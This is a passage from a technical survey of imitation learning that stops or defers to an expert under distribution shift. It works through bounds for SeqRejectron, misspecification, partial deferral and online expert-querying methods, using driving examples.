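The new quantity, the expert variance σ², measures how much the expert's own random choices affect the cost. Each step contributes the squared difference between the expert's expected remaining cost just before and just after the choice of action, averaged over the expert's trips, and σ² is the sum of these contributions. For example, if the expert tosses a coin between two lanes and one lane costs 0.2 more on average, either choice moves the expected cost by 0.1, so this step adds 0.01 to σ². If the lanes cost the same, the step adds nothing. Random events on the road do not contribute to σ². It is zero for a deterministic expert and never more than C_max².

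A small σ helps because D² is much smaller than D when D is close to zero. At D = 0.01, the square-root term is about 0.024 C_max if σ equals C_max. If σ is zero, that term disappears and the next one is of order 0.0001 C_max, ignoring the logarithm.

Corollary 4.3 gives the resulting rates. Let G = log|Π| + log(8/δ) and s = σ/C_max. With suitable settings, the stopping rate in M and the switched regret divided by C_max are both at most a constant times the largest of

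(s⁴G²/m)^(1/5), (G²/m)^(1/3), (s⁴G²/n)^(1/4) and (G²/n)^(1/2).

The terms with s dominate unless the expert variance is small. With a tolerance of ε on both quantities, they stop dominating when s falls below √ε, so at a tolerance of 1 per cent σ has to be below a tenth of C_max. The table shows how the data needed grows as ε shrinks, and includes the corresponding result for stopped regret.

| Guarantee | Labelled demonstrations | Unlabelled test trajectories |
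|---|---|---|
| Stopped regret, any σ | 1/ε⁵ | 1/ε⁴ |
| Switched regret, σ close to C_max | 1/ε⁵ | 1/ε⁴ |
| Switched regret, σ below √ε × C_max | 1/ε³ | 1/ε² |

For log|Π| = 20, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, the corollary requires about 630 million labelled demonstrations when σ is small and about 6.3 trillion when σ equals C_max. Goel and colleagues prove that 1/ε³ is unavoidable for stochastic policies, even in tasks with a single decision, but they do not know whether 1/ε⁵ is. For deterministic policies, the late-stop argument above requires only 1/ε².

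### A stronger guarantee for less data?

When σ is small, Goel and colleagues' bound on switched regret shrinks faster than their bound on stopped regret. They find this puzzling because a bound on switched regret seems to guarantee more, since switched regret covers the whole trip and penalises handing over a car that nobody can save. The technical reason is that a variance for stopped regret would have to count costs only up to the stop, so it would depend on a stopping rule that the learner has not yet chosen.

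This can happen on a toll road where every driver pays a toll of 1, either at booth A or further on at booth B. The expert picks the booth by tossing a fair coin. The total is always 1, so the expert variance is zero. Suppose the learner pays at booth A with probability 0.6, and the stopping rule always stops it between the booths. By then the learner has paid 0.6 on average and the expert 0.5, so the stopped regret is 0.1. The switched regret is zero, because the expert takes over and pays at booth B whenever the learner has not paid at A.

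The learner can have zero switched regret and still have stopped regret, so switched regret is not always the stronger measure. The rule also creates variance, because the stop falls between the booths. If we count only the costs before the stop, the expert's coin toss raises or lowers the expected cost by 0.5, and the variance is 0.25, compared with zero for the full trip.

In this example D² is about 0.005, while the stopped regret is 0.1, or about √(2D²). So a bound on stopped regret that depends only on D² must keep the square root, even for an expert with no variance over the full trip. Goel and colleagues leave open whether a different algorithm or a finer analysis could do better.

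They do offer a partial resolution, which is to compare the learner's cost before the stop with the expert's cost for the whole trip:

J_N(π, τ; c) − J_N(π⋆; c).

This asymmetric version of stopped regret can't exceed the switched regret, because it leaves out the costs after the handover, which are never negative. It therefore has the same faster rates. But it is a lenient measure. On the toll road it is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the learner appears to beat the expert only because it didn't finish the trip.

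### How often will the learner stop in N?

Like the other measure, switched regret does not count the expert's time, so it does not penalize needless stops either. If the learner stops before its first action, the expert drives the whole trip and the switched regret is exactly zero.

SeqRejectron can easily end up stopping at the start of every icy trip. In the validator game, a set of validators loses only when it stops late. Suppose one policy in the version space disagrees with π₀ at the first step of every icy trip. A validator player who always includes that policy never loses, and the car never drives on ice. The learner has little choice, because the expert might be following that policy. A flexible policy class, such as large neural networks, may well contain a policy that matches every dry recording and does something else whenever snow is in view.

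So any limit on stops in N requires an assumption about the shift. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for a single decision, the rejection rate on the test distribution is at most the rate on the training distribution plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. If the learner rejects 1 per cent of training states and the distance is 0.05, it rejects at most 6 per cent of test states.

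For whole trips, the earlier bound by Goel and colleagues adds the probability of a late stop to these two parts. Here d is the distance between the expert's state trajectories in M and in N. Whether the validators would interrupt one of the expert's trips depends only on the states in it, so when the expert drives, the probability of an interruption is at most d higher in N than in M. When π₀ drives, it may depart from the expert unnoticed, slide onto the verge and meet states that the expert never visits. If the validators disagree there, the car stops. The bound needs the extra term for such stops because d describes only the expert's trips.

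With the earlier figures for 100,000 trajectories of each kind, this extra term makes up most of the bound. If d is 0.05, the stopping rate in N is at most 3.1 + 5 + 26 = 34 per cent. If M and N are identical, the bound is still 29 per cent, even though Theorem 3.1 limits the stopping rate in M to 6.2 per cent.

For deterministic policies, a small change to the argument removes most of this gap. Whether a stop would be late on one of the expert's trips also depends only on the states, and the labelled demonstrations already limit late stops in M to 3.1 per cent. We can therefore carry both events over from M to N together and add d only once. This limits the stopping rate in N to at most 2Z/m + d, or about 11 per cent in this example.

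The harder problem is that d can be large even for mild shifts. Suppose M has no skids, and N differs only in that each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a small skid. Over 600 steps, 45 per cent of trips in N contain a skid, so d is 0.45. If every frame in N shows snow on the verge and no frame in M does, d is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, even if the snow makes no difference to the driving.

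The learner can get a more useful figure by running π₀ and the validators on film that it did not use to choose them, and recording the share of trips on which they disagree. This estimates how often the rule would interrupt the expert in N, without any assumption about d. The car's own stopping rate exceeds that share by at most the late-stop rate. If the validators would have interrupted 80 per cent of the filmed trips, the company learns before deployment that the car will be of little use in N.

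### What methods that keep acting assume

A car that stops on every icy trip is safe by this standard but never completes those trips. Other methods, like the worst-case approach to imitation discussed earlier, try to finish the trip despite the shift, assuming it stays within some limit. In one version of robust reinforcement learning that Goel and colleagues describe, an adversary learns to apply destabilising forces while the policy learns to withstand them. Domain randomisation trains a policy in many simulated environments that differ in, for instance, friction, mass or actuator delay, so that real conditions fall within the range. Researchers have used it to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube.

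Suppose a car travels at 50 kilometres an hour and needs about 12 metres to brake on dry asphalt, 25 on a wet road and 98 on ice. A robust controller designed for dry and wet roads leaves at least 25 metres for braking and completes its trips on both. On ice it can overshoot by 73 metres, and it gets no warning that it wasn't designed for that road. A controller designed for ice as well can drive on all three roads, but if it cannot tell them apart, it has to leave 98 metres even on dry asphalt.

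When their assumptions are roughly right, these methods let a learner keep acting after conditions change, which a stopping rule cannot do. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* reports better performance than standard approaches under shifts such as changes in friction, actuation or sensor noise. In the ice-patch experiment by Gu and colleagues, the two controllers whose training included ice covered most of the track on average, whereas a car that stops at the first sign of ice would not have got past the first patch. But neither controller reliably finished the track, so both still needed a way to stop.

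Goel and colleagues call their approach complementary to these methods, and it should be possible to combine them. If M is a simulator that draws the friction at random for each trip, and the friction is part of the state, completeness requires the learner to finish nearly all trips across that whole range. The stopping rule then handles roads with friction outside that range. Goel and colleagues also suggest using partial knowledge of the shift, such as a limit on its size, to reduce stops in N. When no expert is available, a car could also hand over to a more cautious program. Goel and colleagues cite a method that switches from a reinforcement-learning policy to a more conservative cloned one when it is uncertain, but this method has no theoretical guarantee.

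### Putting a price on the handover

Another way to discourage needless stops is to penalize handing work to the expert. Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, do this for programs that produce a sequence of outputs, such as the words of a summary. In their *one-time deferral*, a predictor that needs little computation produces the beginning of the sequence and an expert completes it. Before the predictor starts, a separate model called the rejector reads the input and picks j, the position where the expert takes over. The expert produces the whole sequence if j = 1, and the predictor does if j is one more than the sequence's length.

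The rejector learns to minimise the predictor's loss up to the handover plus a penalty for using the expert for the rest. This penalty can include the errors that remain after the expert has finished and a term that grows with the amount of work handed over. As with switched regret, a bad start counts against the predictor if the expert cannot repair it, but the workload term also penalises handing over everything, which switched regret does not.

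One of Rayan and Tewari's tasks was the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, in this case 50. A neural network chose the first part of the tour. Gurobi, a slower but more accurate optimisation program, then completed the tour but could not change the first part. Rayan and Tewari plotted the excess length of the tours against the number of cities handed over and measured the area under the curve, so a smaller area is better. Their one-time rejector reduced this area by 11.5 per cent compared with random handovers. The best method that handed over either the whole tour or nothing reduced it by 6.2 per cent. Choosing the handover point by the network's own confidence was 4 to 6 per cent worse than random.

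In the other task, a small language model began a news summary of at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and a larger one finished it. One-time deferral improved on random handovers by 2.4 per cent, but the standard deviation over five runs was 4 percentage points, so this is weak evidence of a gain. A version in which the larger model could supply individual tokens had a larger improvement of 7.6 per cent. Rayan and Tewari also found that the one-time rejector worked better with a coarser set of handover points than when it could choose any position, especially for summaries, perhaps because neighbouring points make almost no difference to the result.

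Rayan and Tewari's rejector trains on examples with known answers and known costs, information that a selective imitator lacks, and they do not consider a shift between training and test. Their rejector also fixes the handover point at the start, whereas SeqRejectron checks the validators at every step. A car that chose its handover point from the first camera image could not react to a patch of ice halfway through the trip.

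## What if no available policy matches the expert?

SeqRejectron's guarantee requires the policy class Π to contain the expert's policy, because the validator game protects the learner against every policy in the version space, and this helps only if the expert's policy is among them. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why Π may not contain the expert's policy, a problem called *misspecification*. A self-driving car may not recognise the hand gestures that human drivers obey at junctions. A humanoid robot has different joints from the person it copies, and wear changes a robot's dynamics over time. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) adds the case of an expert who uses the whole history while the learner's policies depend only on the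 current state.

Suppose a police officer sometimes directs traffic at a junction. The expert obeys the officer, but every policy in Π depends only on the traffic lights. If the officer overrides the lights in the dry recordings, Π may contain no policy that fits them exactly. In that case, the version space is empty and SeqRejectron has no base policy to start from.

If officers appear only in N, the failure is harder to notice. The version space may then contain many policies that fit the recordings, all of which drive on at a green light. When an officer signals the car to stop, the expert would brake, but the base policy and its validators would all keep going. More demonstrations from M would not help, because no policy in Π can respond to the officer.

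### Measuring the mismatch

Goel and colleagues extend their method to this case for deterministic policies and a deterministic expert. For a policy π in Π, let d_M(π) be the probability that π disagrees with the expert anywhere on one of the expert's trips in M, and let d_N(π) be the same probability in N. The misspecification level is

Δ = min over π in Π of max(d_M(π), d_N(π)).

Δ is small only if a single policy does well in both environments. If officers override the lights on 1 per cent of trips in each environment, and the best policy matches the expert on all other trips, Δ is 0.01.

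As with plain cloning, Δ can be large on long tasks, because rare errors affect many trips if they are spread thinly over the steps. At 1 error in 10,000 states, about 45 per cent of 6,000-step trips contain at least one error. Keeping that share to 1 per cent for 600-step trips requires an error rate of about 1 in 60,000. The horizon H can therefore affect the guarantee through Δ, even though it does not appear in the bounds.

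Δ also doesn't measure how harmful a departure is. If the expert always passes a pothole on the left and every policy in Π passes it on the right, each such trip counts as a departure, even if both routes are equally safe.

The learner can estimate one part of this mismatch, d_M, from the recordings. It cannot estimate the other part, d_N, because the film of N omits the expert's actions. The lowest d_M in the class is a lower bound on Δ but gives no upper bound.

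### Putting a price on disagreement with the recordings

Let d̂_M(π) be the share of the m recorded trips on which π disagrees with the expert at least once. Goel and colleagues' Algorithm 4 works as follows:

1. Choose the policy with the lowest d̂_M as the base policy, π₀.
2. Use the recordings and the film to compute a distribution q over sets of K validators from anywhere in Π.
3. Draw one set, Φ, from q.
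4. Act with π₀, and stop before the first action on which any validator in Φ disagrees.

Step 2 uses a modified version of the validator game. The challenger may now pick any policy in Π, but pays a penalty of Λ times that policy's d̂_M. The validator player pays Λ times the average d̂_M of the K validators. If L(π, Φ) is again the late-stop rate on the n test trips, the challenger's payoff is

L(π, Φ) − Λ d̂_M(π) + (Λ/K) × (the sum of d̂_M over the validators in Φ).

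With Λ = 10, a challenger that picks a policy departing from the expert on 3 per cent of the recordings incurs a penalty of 0.3. Rejectron's penalty of m + 1 ruled out any policy that disagreed on even one training state. Λ is usually much lower than m + 1, so a policy that fits the recordings imperfectly can still be useful as a validator.

The earlier proof still works because the same penalty applies to both players. If the validator player copies the challenger's distribution, the two penalties cancel on average, leaving only the late-stop rate. So for some q, the challenger's expected payoff is at most 1/(K + 1) whichever policy the challenger picks.

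Lemma 5.1 follows by considering particular choices for the challenger. If the challenger picks π₀, the late-stop rate is zero because π₀ never disagrees with itself. Only the penalties are left, which gives

E[sum of d̂_M over the validators] ≤ K d̂_M(π₀) + 1/Λ.

So the validators together depart from the expert on the recordings only slightly more often than K copies of π₀ would. For any other policy π, the same q satisfies

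E[L(π, Φ)] ≤ Λ(d̂_M(π) − d̂_M(π₀)) + 1/K.

The protection therefore weakens for policies that fit the recordings less well than π₀. With Λ = K = 10, the late-stop rate is at most 10 per cent against a policy that fits equally well, and at most 40 per cent against one that departs on an extra 3 per cent of the recordings. A larger Λ keeps the validators closer to the recordings, which reduces stops in M but weakens protection against worse-fitting policies.

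Goel and colleagues prove that q exists and note that repeated play could approximate it, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

### Why the learner draws only one set

The original algorithm merges several validator sets so that one bad draw does little harm. Merging adds few stops in M because every validator fits all the demonstrations. When no available policy matches the expert, each validator may depart from the expert on some ordinary trips, and each departure can stop the car.

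Suppose Δ = 0.01, K = Λ = 10 and the data are unlimited. The validators in a single set then add at most 10 × 0.01 + 1/10 = 0.2 to the stopping rate on average. For seven merged sets, the same calculation gives a bound of 1.4, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

If a car draws only one set from q, the guarantees hold on average over that random draw. A car that draws a bad set and keeps it may do much worse than the average on every trip. One remedy is to draw a new set before each trip, so that the guarantees hold on average over the car's own trips.

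### What a 1 per cent mismatch costs

Let Z = (K + 1) log|Π| + log(4/δ). Theorem 5.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, both of the following hold:

E[α_M(π₀, τ)] ≤ (K + 1)Δ + 1/Λ + 2(K + 1)√(Z/2m)

E[Regret_N(π₀, τ; c)] ≤ C_max (Δ + ΛΔ + 1/K + 2Λ√(Z/2m) + √(Z/2n)).

Both expectations are averages over the draw of Φ. With unlimited data, the terms that contain m and n vanish. For Δ = 0.01 and K = Λ = 10, this leaves:

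| Quantity | Calculation | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Average stopping rate in M | 11 × 0.01 + 1/10 | 0.21 |
| Average stopped regret in N, divided by C_max | 0.01 + 10 × 0.01 + 1/10 | 0.21 |

A mismatch on 1 per cent of trips therefore leaves both bounds at about 20 per cent, however much data the learner has. Without a dynamics shift, the same base policy would deviate from the expert on at most 1 per cent of trips, so its regret would be at most 0.01 C_max even if it never stopped.

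The regret bound comes from comparing the expert with π̃, the policy in Π that achieves Δ. Suppose π₀ departs from the expert on an icy trip before any validator stops it. Either π̃ also departs from the expert somewhere on that trip, which has probability at most Δ, or π̃ matches the expert throughout. In the second case, π₀ has also departed from π̃ before any validator stopped it. Lemma 5.1 limits the rate of such late stops to ΛΔ + 1/K when data are unlimited.

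K = Λ = 10 is the best choice for this Δ. In general, the best value for K and Λ is about 1/√Δ, which gives a floor of about 2√Δ + Δ for both bounds. Reducing the floor to 1 per cent requires a Δ of about 1 in 40,000 trips. Above a Δ of about 17 per cent, the bounds exceed 1 and guarantee nothing. Goel and colleagues describe this decline as graceful. The bounds do weaken gradually, but because of the square root, even a small mismatch raises the floor considerably.

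Choosing K and Λ well also requires knowing Δ. If a user believes Δ is 0.0001 and sets K = Λ = 100, the expected floor is about 2 per cent. If Δ is really 0.01, both bounds are 1.02.

### Can a better algorithm avoid the square root?

Suppose each trip involves one decision, and each of ten junctions comes up on 1 per cent of dry trips and 10 per cent of icy ones. The expert drives through all ten on dry trips. On icy trips, an officer stands at one of the ten, and the expert brakes only there. Π contains a policy that drives through every junction and, for each of the ten, a policy that brakes only there. The policy that brakes at the officer's junction differs from the expert on 1 per cent of dry trips and no icy ones, so Δ is 0.01.

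The car cannot tell from the recordings or from any policy in Π which junction the officer is at. If it stops at r of the ten junctions and drives through the rest, it stops on r per cent of dry trips. If the officer is equally likely to be at any of the ten, the car also makes an error on (10 − r) per cent of icy trips on average. The two rates add up to 10 per cent, or √Δ, whatever r is. A stopping rule that could recognise the officer would do better, but these validators cannot, because they all come from Π.

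Goldwasser and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind for single decisions. They assume that some policy's error rate is at most η, a known value, on both the training and test distributions, and they allow a state's correct action to differ between the two. Under these assumptions, no learner can guarantee that its errors and rejections stay below a constant times √η. Rejectron comes close to that limit.

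Limited data raises the bounds further. Corollary 5.2 shows that, with suitable K and Λ, both are of order

√Δ + (log|Π|/m)^(1/5) + (log|Π|/n)^(1/3),

up to logarithmic factors. Halving the second term takes 32 times as many labelled demonstrations, whereas halving the bounds of the original algorithm takes about four times as many. One reason is that Λ multiplies any error in the estimates of d_M.

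With 100,000 trajectories of each kind, log|Π| = 20, δ = 0.05 and the same Δ, K and Λ as before, the stopping rate is bounded by about 0.95 and the regret by about 0.91 C_max. The bounds were 0.062 and 0.26 C_max when Π contained the expert's policy. Reducing the sampling term in the stopping bound to 0.01 would take about 540 million labelled demonstrations.

### When the film shows a different driver

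The dashcam example already strained the assumption that the same expert acts in M and N. Goel and colleagues' Proposition 5.3 relaxes it. One deterministic expert, π^tr, provides the demonstrations in M, and another, π^te, appears in the film of N. Neither has to be in Π. The new mismatch is

Δ_off = min over π in Π of max(d_M^tr(π), d_N^te(π)),

where d_M^tr measures departures from π^tr in M and d_N^te measures departures from π^te in N. Algorithm 4 then has the same guarantee as in Corollary 5.2, with Δ_off in place of Δ and with regret measured against π^te.

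Δ_off does not depend on how the training expert would drive on ice. Suppose a driver from a warm country provides the dry recordings and a Norwegian driver appears in the icy film. Δ_off is small if a single policy in Π drives like the warm-country driver on dry roads and like the Norwegian on ice. But the learner has no record of the Norwegian's actions, so it cannot check whether such a policy exists.

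No stopping rule can avoid the square root here. In the ten-junction example, we can replace the officer with a second driver who habitually brakes at one of the junctions. The state then contains no information about which junction it is, even for a rule that uses information outside Π.

Goel and colleagues motivate the result with film from many drivers, but the proposition covers only one deterministic test expert. A natural extension would average the departures over the drivers. Suppose 20 per cent of the filmed trips reach an amber light, where half the drivers brake and half continue. Any deterministic policy then departs from the filmed driver on at least 10 per cent of trips. At a Δ_off of 0.1, the floor is about 73 per cent.

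### Other ways to handle misspecification

One response is to enlarge Π until it contains the expert's policy. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) describes a family of tasks in which this takes an exponentially large class, although a two-dimensional class of value functions (estimates of each action's long-run result) covers every expert in the family. The amount of data needed may still be manageable, since it depends on the size of Π only through log|Π|, but the learner could not list all the policies in Π and might have to stop more often.

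Misspecification can also make the demonstrations less informative. In a constructed example from *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026), the expert usually takes an action that no student policy can take. The demonstrations show which of the other two actions is better only when the expert takes one of them. The less often this happens, the more demonstrations an offline learner needs.

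Rohatgi and colleagues study learning from recordings without a dynamics shift. They show that ordinary cloning with the log loss can pick a policy much worse than the best one in Π. The squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's trajectory distributions can be about H times as large for the cloned policy as for the best one.

The policy with the fewest errors per step may not be the one that errs on the fewest trips. Suppose policy A errs at 60 steps on 1 per cent of trips, and policy B errs at one step on 10 per cent of trips. B averages fewer errors per trip (0.1 compared with 0.6), so training that counts errors at each step would select B. Step 1 of Algorithm 4 would select A, because A departs from the expert on a tenth as many trips. Replacing step 1 with ordinary training could therefore produce a base policy with a much higher d_M.

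Rohatgi and colleagues show that the *ρ-estimator*, which compares the probabilities that policies assign to whole trajectories, avoids the factor of H. But it requires solving a min-max problem, which makes it impractical for large classes. They also prove that any method that minimises a sum of per-step losses incurs the factor of H in the worst case, though the mismatch in their example is only 2^(−H). For a simple class of sequence models, they show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can remove almost all of the dependence on H.

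Other methods may also need only recordings. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) credits Moulin and colleagues with a 2025 method that imitates a single expert offline without assuming that the policy class contains the expert's policy.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues instead let the learner practise to find out which mistakes seriously hurt its performance, and they judge it by its results rather than by exact agreement with the expert. In one of their examples, a humanoid robot that cannot jump high enough to dunk a basketball might learn a layup instead. If every demonstration is a dunk, this robot has a Δ of 1, no matter how often its layups score.

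Their algorithm GUITAR alternates between learning a reward that separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's and improving the policy by reinforcement learning on that reward. To reduce the amount of practice needed, it starts the learner from selected states partway through the task. An earlier method took these states from the expert's demonstrations, but a misspecified learner may be unable to reach them. GUITAR can add states from policies that the learner can carry out.

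With unlimited demonstrations, the part of GUITAR's regret bound that comes from misspecification is H × ε_Π, where ε_Π measures how far the improvements available within Π fall short of the best possible improvements, in the worst case over policies and rewards. If ε_Π does not grow with the horizon H, this part grows only linearly with H. Some such condition is necessary for efficient learning. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a result by Jia and colleagues showing that, without one, a learner may need about as many queries as there are policies in Π, even if it can ask how good the expert considers each action.

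In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze where a barrier blocked the expert's route. GUITAR was the only interactive method to solve the version with the greatest mismatch. However, its starting states came from the best policy the robot could carry out, which is a large hint. In another experiment, the learner's limb lengths and joint ranges differed from the expert's. GUITAR learned faster than a standard method that always started from the beginning of the task, and cloning consistently performed poorly.

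Espinosa-Dice and colleagues note that their analysis does not account for whether a policy can recover from a mistake, which matters in tasks where a single error can be irreversible. Using GUITAR on ice would also require the car to practise on ice or in an accurate simulator of it, and the selective learner can do neither.

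## What if the learner can ask the expert during the task?

A car that cannot practise on ice may still have the expert on board. A selective learner stops at the icy junction on every trip because it never learns what the expert does there. If the expert can answer, the car asks once, rules out every policy that disagrees with the answer, and handles the junction alone from then on.

The learner that Goel and colleagues study cannot ask the expert during the task, because it fixes its base policy and validators before the run. A learner that can ask does not need film of N, since it can wait until it meets a difficult state, but an expert has to be available for the whole run. The number of questions then replaces the stopping rate as the quantity to measure, and it has to be small enough to justify the expert's time. Unlike in a one-time handover, the expert supplies only one action per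 question, and the learner then carries on.

### Acting on the lowest probability

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study a learner in a single unbroken run. Earlier theory assumed that the task restarts, which they compare to giving a driving program a new car after every crash. They assume nothing about the dynamics, so their setting allows the roads to change from dry to icy halfway through the run.

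The learner starts with a finite or countable class Π that contains the expert's policy, and gives each policy π a prior weight w(π). The weights add up to 1. Policies may be stochastic and may depend on the whole history. At each step, the learner does the following:

1. Compute each policy's posterior weight, which is proportional to its prior weight multiplied by the probabilities it gave to the expert's answers so far.
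2. Rank the policies by posterior weight. Keep a policy in the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. (This α is a parameter that the user sets, unrelated to the stopping rate α_M.)
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives it, and take the action with that probability.
4. Use the remaining probability to ask the expert, who then chooses the action.

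Suppose the car comes to a fork and the top set contains two policies. One goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and the other goes each way with probability 0.5. The car takes each direction on its own with the lower of the two policies' probabilities, so it goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks the expert with the remaining probability of 0.2.

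If the policies are deterministic, this is the unanimity rule applied to the top set. When all the policies choose the same action, its lowest probability is 1 and the car acts. When they differ, every action's lowest probability is 0 and the car always asks.

Only the expert's answers change the weights, because the car's own choices carry no information about the expert. If the two policies start with equal weight and the expert answers "left", the first policy's weight rises to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or about 0.58. With α = 0.01, the second policy leaves the top set when its weight falls below 1 per cent. If the expert follows the first policy, the second drops out after about 56 answers on average. The car asks at one fork in five, so it passes about 280 forks before it can drive without help.

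After that, the car never asks at a fork again. If chance answers have removed the expert's policy from the top set, the mistake is permanent. By Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 2, the expert's policy stays in the top set for the entire run with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. Here α = 0.01 and w = 0.5, so the risk of this mistake is at most 2 per cent.

### How often the learner asks

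Write θ_t for the probability of asking at step t, and |A| for the number of actions. Theorem 1 states that

E[θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ s, where s = |A| (24/w + 12) / α³.

This bound on the sum of the cubes allows the learner to keep asking forever. If θ_t were 1/√t at every step, for example, the cubes would add up to only about 2.6, but the car would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps. The theorem does imply that the expected number of questions in the first t steps is at most s^(1/3) t^(2/3). This limit only quadruples when the run is eight times as long, so the expected share of steps with a question tends to zero.

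In practice, s is far too large to plan with. For the two policies at the fork, s is 120 million. Until the car has passed that many forks, the bound on the number of questions is larger than the number of steps taken. By contrast, the calculation above gave about 56 questions.

A smaller α makes the learner less likely to discard the expert's policy, but it also keeps more of the other policies in the top set, so the learner asks more questions. Since α has to be below w, s grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. If all policies start with equal weight, this means s grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of policies, whereas SeqRejectron's data requirement grows with the logarithm of that number. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a weakness and do not know whether a better rate is possible. They suggest letting the expert choose every action for an initial period, which quickly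 raises the weight of the expert's policy if many of the other policies disagree with it then. Recorded demonstrations could serve the same purpose.

Their toy example suggests that the learner can do much better than the theorem. A travel agent sends restaurant requests for three clients. Each request has four yes-or-no features, such as a Michelin star. For each client, the agent says yes to each feature with a set probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 possible policies. A client leaves if the requests ever look 100 times more likely under some other set of probabilities. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the learner asked an average of about 487 questions per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, or roughly one for every 25 requests, and no client left. With equal prior weights, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

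### Unlikely events stay unlikely

As long as the expert's policy is in the top set, the lowest-probability rule makes each action at most 1 + θ_t times as likely as it would be if the expert were driving. This is because the car never chooses an action on its own with more than the expert's probability, and when it asks, the expert chooses. At the fork, if the expert goes right with probability 0.3, the car goes right with probability 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, which is 1.2 times the expert's probability.

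These factors multiply over the run. After ten such forks, a particular sequence of turns is at most about six times (1.2¹⁰) as likely under the learner as under the expert. As questions become rarer, the factors approach 1, but their product can still grow.

Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 5 turns this into a bound on any event in the first t steps, such as a crash. Let p be the event's probability when the expert drives throughout. For very small p, the probability that the event happens while the expert's policy has stayed in the top set is at most roughly

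t² s / (ln(1/p))³.

This form comes from bounding two kinds of run separately. If the cubes add up to at most some limit S, the product of the factors is at most exp(t^(2/3) S^(1/3)), so the event stays unlikely if p is small enough. The cubes add up to more than S with probability at most s/S, by Markov's inequality. Choosing S to balance the two cases gives the formula, apart from smaller terms.

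The theorem also requires the dynamics and the expert to respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. The bound holds even if the event can be arbitrarily bad, whereas Goel and colleagues' regret bounds are multiples of C_max.

But the logarithm makes the bound extremely weak. With the values of α and w from the fork example and t = 1,000, the bound is below 1 per cent only if p is below about 10⁻⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰. The theorem is more informative about things the expert never does. If the expert never turns into a one-way street, the expert's policy gives that action probability zero. As long as that policy is still in the top set, the lowest probability in the set is also zero, so the car never makes that turn either.

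### Experts who give noisy answers

Cohen and colleagues' learner tries to reproduce the expert's randomness. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) instead treats the randomness as noise and defines the right action as the one the expert is most likely to name. The *margin* of a state is the gap between the probabilities of the expert's most likely and second most likely answers. If the expert says "brake" 55 per cent of the time and "keep going" 45 per cent, the margin is 0.1.

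SAGE, an algorithm for single decisions, uses a regression method to estimate the expert's probabilities. At each new state, it considers all the models that stay close to its past predictions at the states where it asked the expert. If these models differ enough from its current estimate that another action might be the right one, it asks the expert. SAGE has already chosen its own action by then, so the answer improves later decisions but can't prevent a mistake in this one.

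Let T be the number of decisions and T_ε the number of them with a margin of at most ε. Up to constants and logarithms, the following bounds hold for every ε:

regret ≤ ε T_ε + R/ε

questions ≤ T_ε + R × E/ε².

R is the total regret of the regression method, which is about log|F| for a finite class F of models. E is the *eluder dimension*, which measures how many times the learner can be wrong about a new state after fitting the earlier ones. More exactly, it is the length of the longest list of states such that, at each one, some model differs noticeably from the true one despite nearly matching it at all the earlier states.

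Suppose T is a million, 10,000 of the decisions have a margin of at most 0.1, log|F| is 20 and E is 10. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is at most 0.1 × 10,000 + 20/0.1 = 1,200, and the number of questions is at most 10,000 + 20 × 10/0.01 = 30,000, or 3 per cent of the decisions. Each low-margin decision adds little to the regret, because either action is nearly as likely to match the expert's answer, but the learner may have to ask a question at every one of them.

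The eluder dimension affects only the number of questions. For linear models it is about the number of dimensions, but in the town where each policy brakes at exactly one junction, it is close to the number of junctions, because every new junction can surprise the learner. Sekhari and colleagues prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. For T decisions, they describe a class of √T models for which any learner that asks fewer than √T questions has a regret of at least √T in some case. When T is a million, √T is 1,000.

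Their imitation-learning algorithm, RAVIOLI, extends this approach to repeated trips of H steps. A learner's mistakes may take it to states where the expert is also unsure. For instance, a driver may be confident everywhere on the road but not know how to get out of a ditch. RAVIOLI's bounds count low-margin states only along the path of a noiseless expert, who always takes the most likely action. States in the ditch therefore add nothing to that count, even if the car often ends up there.

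Asking is especially valuable when the expert is noisy. Sekhari and colleagues show that the number of demonstrations needed to learn from recordings alone can then grow exponentially with H. For example, if the expert takes the best action 60 per cent of the time, only about one recording in 120 billion shows the best action 50 times in a row, so the recordings may never reach the states that matter. A learner that asks can try to reach those states itself. It can also ask several experts, none of whom has to be good at everything. In chess, one might know openings and another endgames.

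### Asking between trips which actions are safe

So far, disagreement has been a reason for the learner to stop or ask. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) also uses it to decide where the learner should go next. The paper's algorithm, SABRE, learns by reinforcement instead of imitation. It tries to maximize reward, and a person tells it only whether a given action in a given state is safe. The person answers between episodes, so they don't need to watch the learner in real time. The running example is a cleaning robot that must not roll down the stairs.

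SABRE keeps a version space of safety functions, each of which labels every state and action as safe or unsafe. It works as follows:

1. Allow only policies whose every action is safe according to all the functions that fit the labels so far.
2. Create an artificial reward for reaching states where these functions disagree about at least one action, and use reinforcement learning to find an allowed policy that earns a lot of it.
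3. Run that policy for a batch of episodes, then ask for labels for the disputed actions in the states it reached.
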